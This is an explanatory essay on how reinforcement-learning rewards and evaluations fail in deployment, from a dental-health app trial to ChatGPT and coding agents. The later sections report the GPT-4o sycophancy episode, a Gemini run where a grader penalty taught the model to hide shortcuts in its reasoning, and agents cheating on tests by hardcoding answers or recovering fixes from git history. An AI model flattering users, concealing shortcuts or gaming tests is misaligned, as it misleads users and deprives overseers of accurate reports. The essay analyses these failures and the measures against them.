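The designers ran a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The main trial enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday using all participants' data. It randomized every decision about whether to send a message, giving a higher probability to the option that looked better, so researchers could later compare similar moments with and without a message.

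In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they tracked the estimated benefit of a message divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. A steady rise in this ratio could come from learning or from chance, so they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulator where messages had no effect in the situation being examined, and compared those results with the real trial.

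The algorithm appeared to have genuinely learned that messages helped in the evening when a person had brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that messages did not help in the morning if people already brushed well and had opened the app. For mornings after poor brushing and several messages, the estimated benefit had risen just as convincingly, but simulations in which messages had no effect produced the same pattern. Without this check, the researchers would probably have reported the result as a success.

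Trella and colleagues also used a simulator to test their decision to pool everyone's data. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to matter for dental health.

None of this shows that Oralytics improved dental health, or even brushing overall, because every participant had the learning algorithm and the researchers left the planned health analyses to later work.

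The app timed its messages by the usual brushing times that participants had given before the trial. In a later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a message and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the message arrived. The algorithm still credited the message with that session's score, so the reward could not reveal the problem. If a message on time added 20 seconds of brushing and a late one added nothing, the average benefit in these half-days would appear to be about 10 seconds, and the algorithm might wrongly learn that messages were hardly worth sending.

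The designers' simulations could not have revealed this problem, because their model applied each message's effect to the same session's brushing. Changing the penalty for sending a message would not have fixed it. Gullapalli and colleagues instead update each person's expected brushing time as new data arrive. They report that the updated times matched real brushing times better than the fixed schedule did, and they are testing the method in a randomised trial.

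Other faults were ordinary engineering problems. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of Oralytics and of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few phones had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had not waited for its output and had sent blank schedules. In MiWaves, researchers removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, which then gave one person the action meant for another. If nobody had noticed these faults, the algorithms would have learned from messages that people never received or that were meant for somebody else.

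Both teams had written fallback rules in advance. When the Oralytics algorithm crashed, phones used the last schedule they had received. When it could not build a schedule, it sent each message with probability 0.5. Sending messages at random is a sensible default in a trial because the data remain usable.

### Comparing a learned policy with something else

In 2024, Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues reported a trial in which reinforcement learning chose text messages for people with diabetes, and electronic pill bottles measured whether they took their medicine. Among 60 people, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages than without (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1). The comparison group received no messages, so the benefit could have come entirely from getting reminders rather than from the learning used to choose them.

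In a 2022 trial of 278 patients with chronic back pain, John Piette and colleagues tested an algorithm that chose whether each patient received a long call with a therapist, a short call or a recorded message. Its reward included the cost of the therapist's time. These patients did about as well as those who received only long calls, and therapists spent less than half as much time on them. This is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but isolating the algorithm's contribution would require a third group whose calls followed a simple rule and took the same total time.

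### When user ratings became part of the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

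OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

These invented scores show how a change in weights can reverse the preferred answer:

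| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The preference switches when ratings account for 40% of the total. A designer who tested only small increases in the weight might stay below that point and see no change in behaviour.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. Users' ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings.

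OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model looked good before release, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In a randomised test with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The user test was out-of-sample in that the model was talking to new people. But it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers people preferred, so it favored agreeable answers, as the reward did. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on users' immediate approval. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such impressions as possible grounds for blocking a release,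 even when the metrics are good.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google reported a different specification error in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it at length.

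A model can avoid such a penalty by solving the problem properly or by not mentioning the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point but loses 2 if the grader detects it. If the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 20% of those it does not, a mentioned shortcut earns −0.8 points on average and an unmentioned one earns 0.6. An honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time earns only 0.3, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts.

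Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Over the run, features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. Since the terms declined much more than the mentioned shortcuts did, the model probably also said less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

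In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept using such terms at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the misplaced penalty changed what the model wrote. It does not show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, which might have increased anyway as the model got better at earning reward. The evidence also comes from one small run and one comparison, which Google analysed afterwards.

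The fix is to show the grader only the solution. Training then does not reward the model for hiding shortcuts in its reasoning, so designers can still read the reasoning to look for them.

### How often coding agents game their tests

Coding agents work on whole programs, and automated tests usually measure their success. In 2026, several groups measured how often agents pass such tests without doing the job. They ran released models in artificial settings, so their figures don't measure how often customers encounter the problem.

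Giving an agent a task with no honest solution makes cheating easy to identify, because every pass must involve a trick. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises results that Anthropic published for two of its models:

| Impossible task | Model | Cheated by default | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
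| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less and responded better to instructions. The older model cheated more on the screen tasks after being told not to, though this could be chance. The coding percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. With only 40 attempts, the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% would mean little.

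Models exploit flaws in their tasks far less often when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can complete properly or by exploiting weaknesses in the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. Some models tried to change the rules of harder tasks. A closely related model to Claude Opus 4.5 cheated at a rate of 45% on impossible tasks, which is compatible with the 0% rate here because a model that can solve the problem has less to gain from cheating.

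*SpecBench* (2026) avoids having to decide what counts as cheating. Agents build software from a written specification and can see one set of tests, while the researchers keep another set hidden. The measure is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The gap is the difference between an agent's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. For example, an agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 percentage points. Pass rates on the visible tests were similar across the study, but the gap grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents stored the expected answers in a table and looked them up. Others wrote features that worked alone but failed to share information with each other.

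The paper calls this gap reward hacking, but the second kind of failure could equally result from poor programming. The gap measures overfitting to the visible tests, whatever its cause. That may be the more useful figure for a customer who wants working software, but it cannot show whether better instructions or a more capable agent would help.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines how models attempt difficult tasks built from real software projects. The researchers had tried to remove easy ways of finding the answers, yet nearly every model they tested attempted to cheat. The projects store their history in git, which can keep old versions even after every label pointing to them has been removed. Some agents searched this storage directly and recovered the version in which human programmers had fixed the problem. Some also recognised that they were in a test and carried on.

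A developer who asked an agent to fix a bug would often be pleased if it found an existing fix. But the researchers wanted to measure whether the agent could write one, so finding one defeats the test. Deleting the stored versions would therefore be better than training agents never to search a project's history. That training could make them less useful, and they might still find another loophole.

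### Releasing a policy in stages

A company can use field experience as an out-of-sample test by releasing a policy gradually. It can start with simulations and its own staff, then include a small random share of users, and expand only if the results are good. At each stage, a comparison group keeps the old policy, so that changes that affect everyone, such as a holiday or a news event, are not mistaken for effects of the update.

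Small test stages catch common problems but miss rare ones. If none of 10,000 test users suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A harm occurring at that rate would affect 150,000 of them.

Short tests also miss slow effects. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One remedy is to keep a small random group on the old policy for months after the release. On social networks, this comparison can still be misleading because users in the group see posts from people whose behaviour the new policy has changed.

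The measure of success should include something that the reward does not. For a recommender trained on watch time, this could be a survey of users a month later, or the share of people who cancel. For a coding agent, it could be hidden tests. If the company later adds the survey to the reward, it will need a new independent measure. The best of many updates may just have been lucky, so a promising result needs to be confirmed with new users.

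Rollback limits the damage when these tests miss a problem. By the Sunday after the GPT-4o release, OpenAI saw that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because the old model still existed and the problem was obvious. However, a rollback cannot undo decisions people made on the model's advice, and if designers train the next model on ratings from flattered users, it could learn the same bias.

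### Which failures become public

A failure becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises the cause and publishes an account. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice because millions of people saw it at once. A recommender that slightly favours videos people later regret watching is harder to detect, because each user sees a different selection and nobody sees what would have been recommended otherwise.

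*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them previously undocumented. According to the paper, researchers usually share such stories informally and seldom write them up. The accounts show that these failures occur in many kinds of system, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because the editors chose them for their interest and nobody knows how many uneventful training runs took place alongside them. Small failures, such as a reward that makes a product 2% worse, are unlikely to be included.

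Companies also find and repair many faulty rewards before release, and have little reason to publish the details. Nobody outside Google would have known about its misplaced penalty if it had not disclosed it. Counting published incidents therefore tends to make more open companies look worse. If two companies each have 100 failures, and one publishes ten while the other publishes one, the first looks ten times worse.

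Published results also overrepresent successes, because reports of live gains from reinforcement learning in recommendation come mainly from the companies that run the systems, and a method that failed in testing is less likely to become a paper. Clinical trials are a partial exception. US government funding required the Oralytics trial to be registered in advance, so outsiders know that it took place and how many people enrolled, whatever its health results turn out to be. Its designers also published a dated list of technical failures, including two occasions when the algorithm was unavailable to more than 20 participants. Commercial recommenders and trading systems have no comparable public register.
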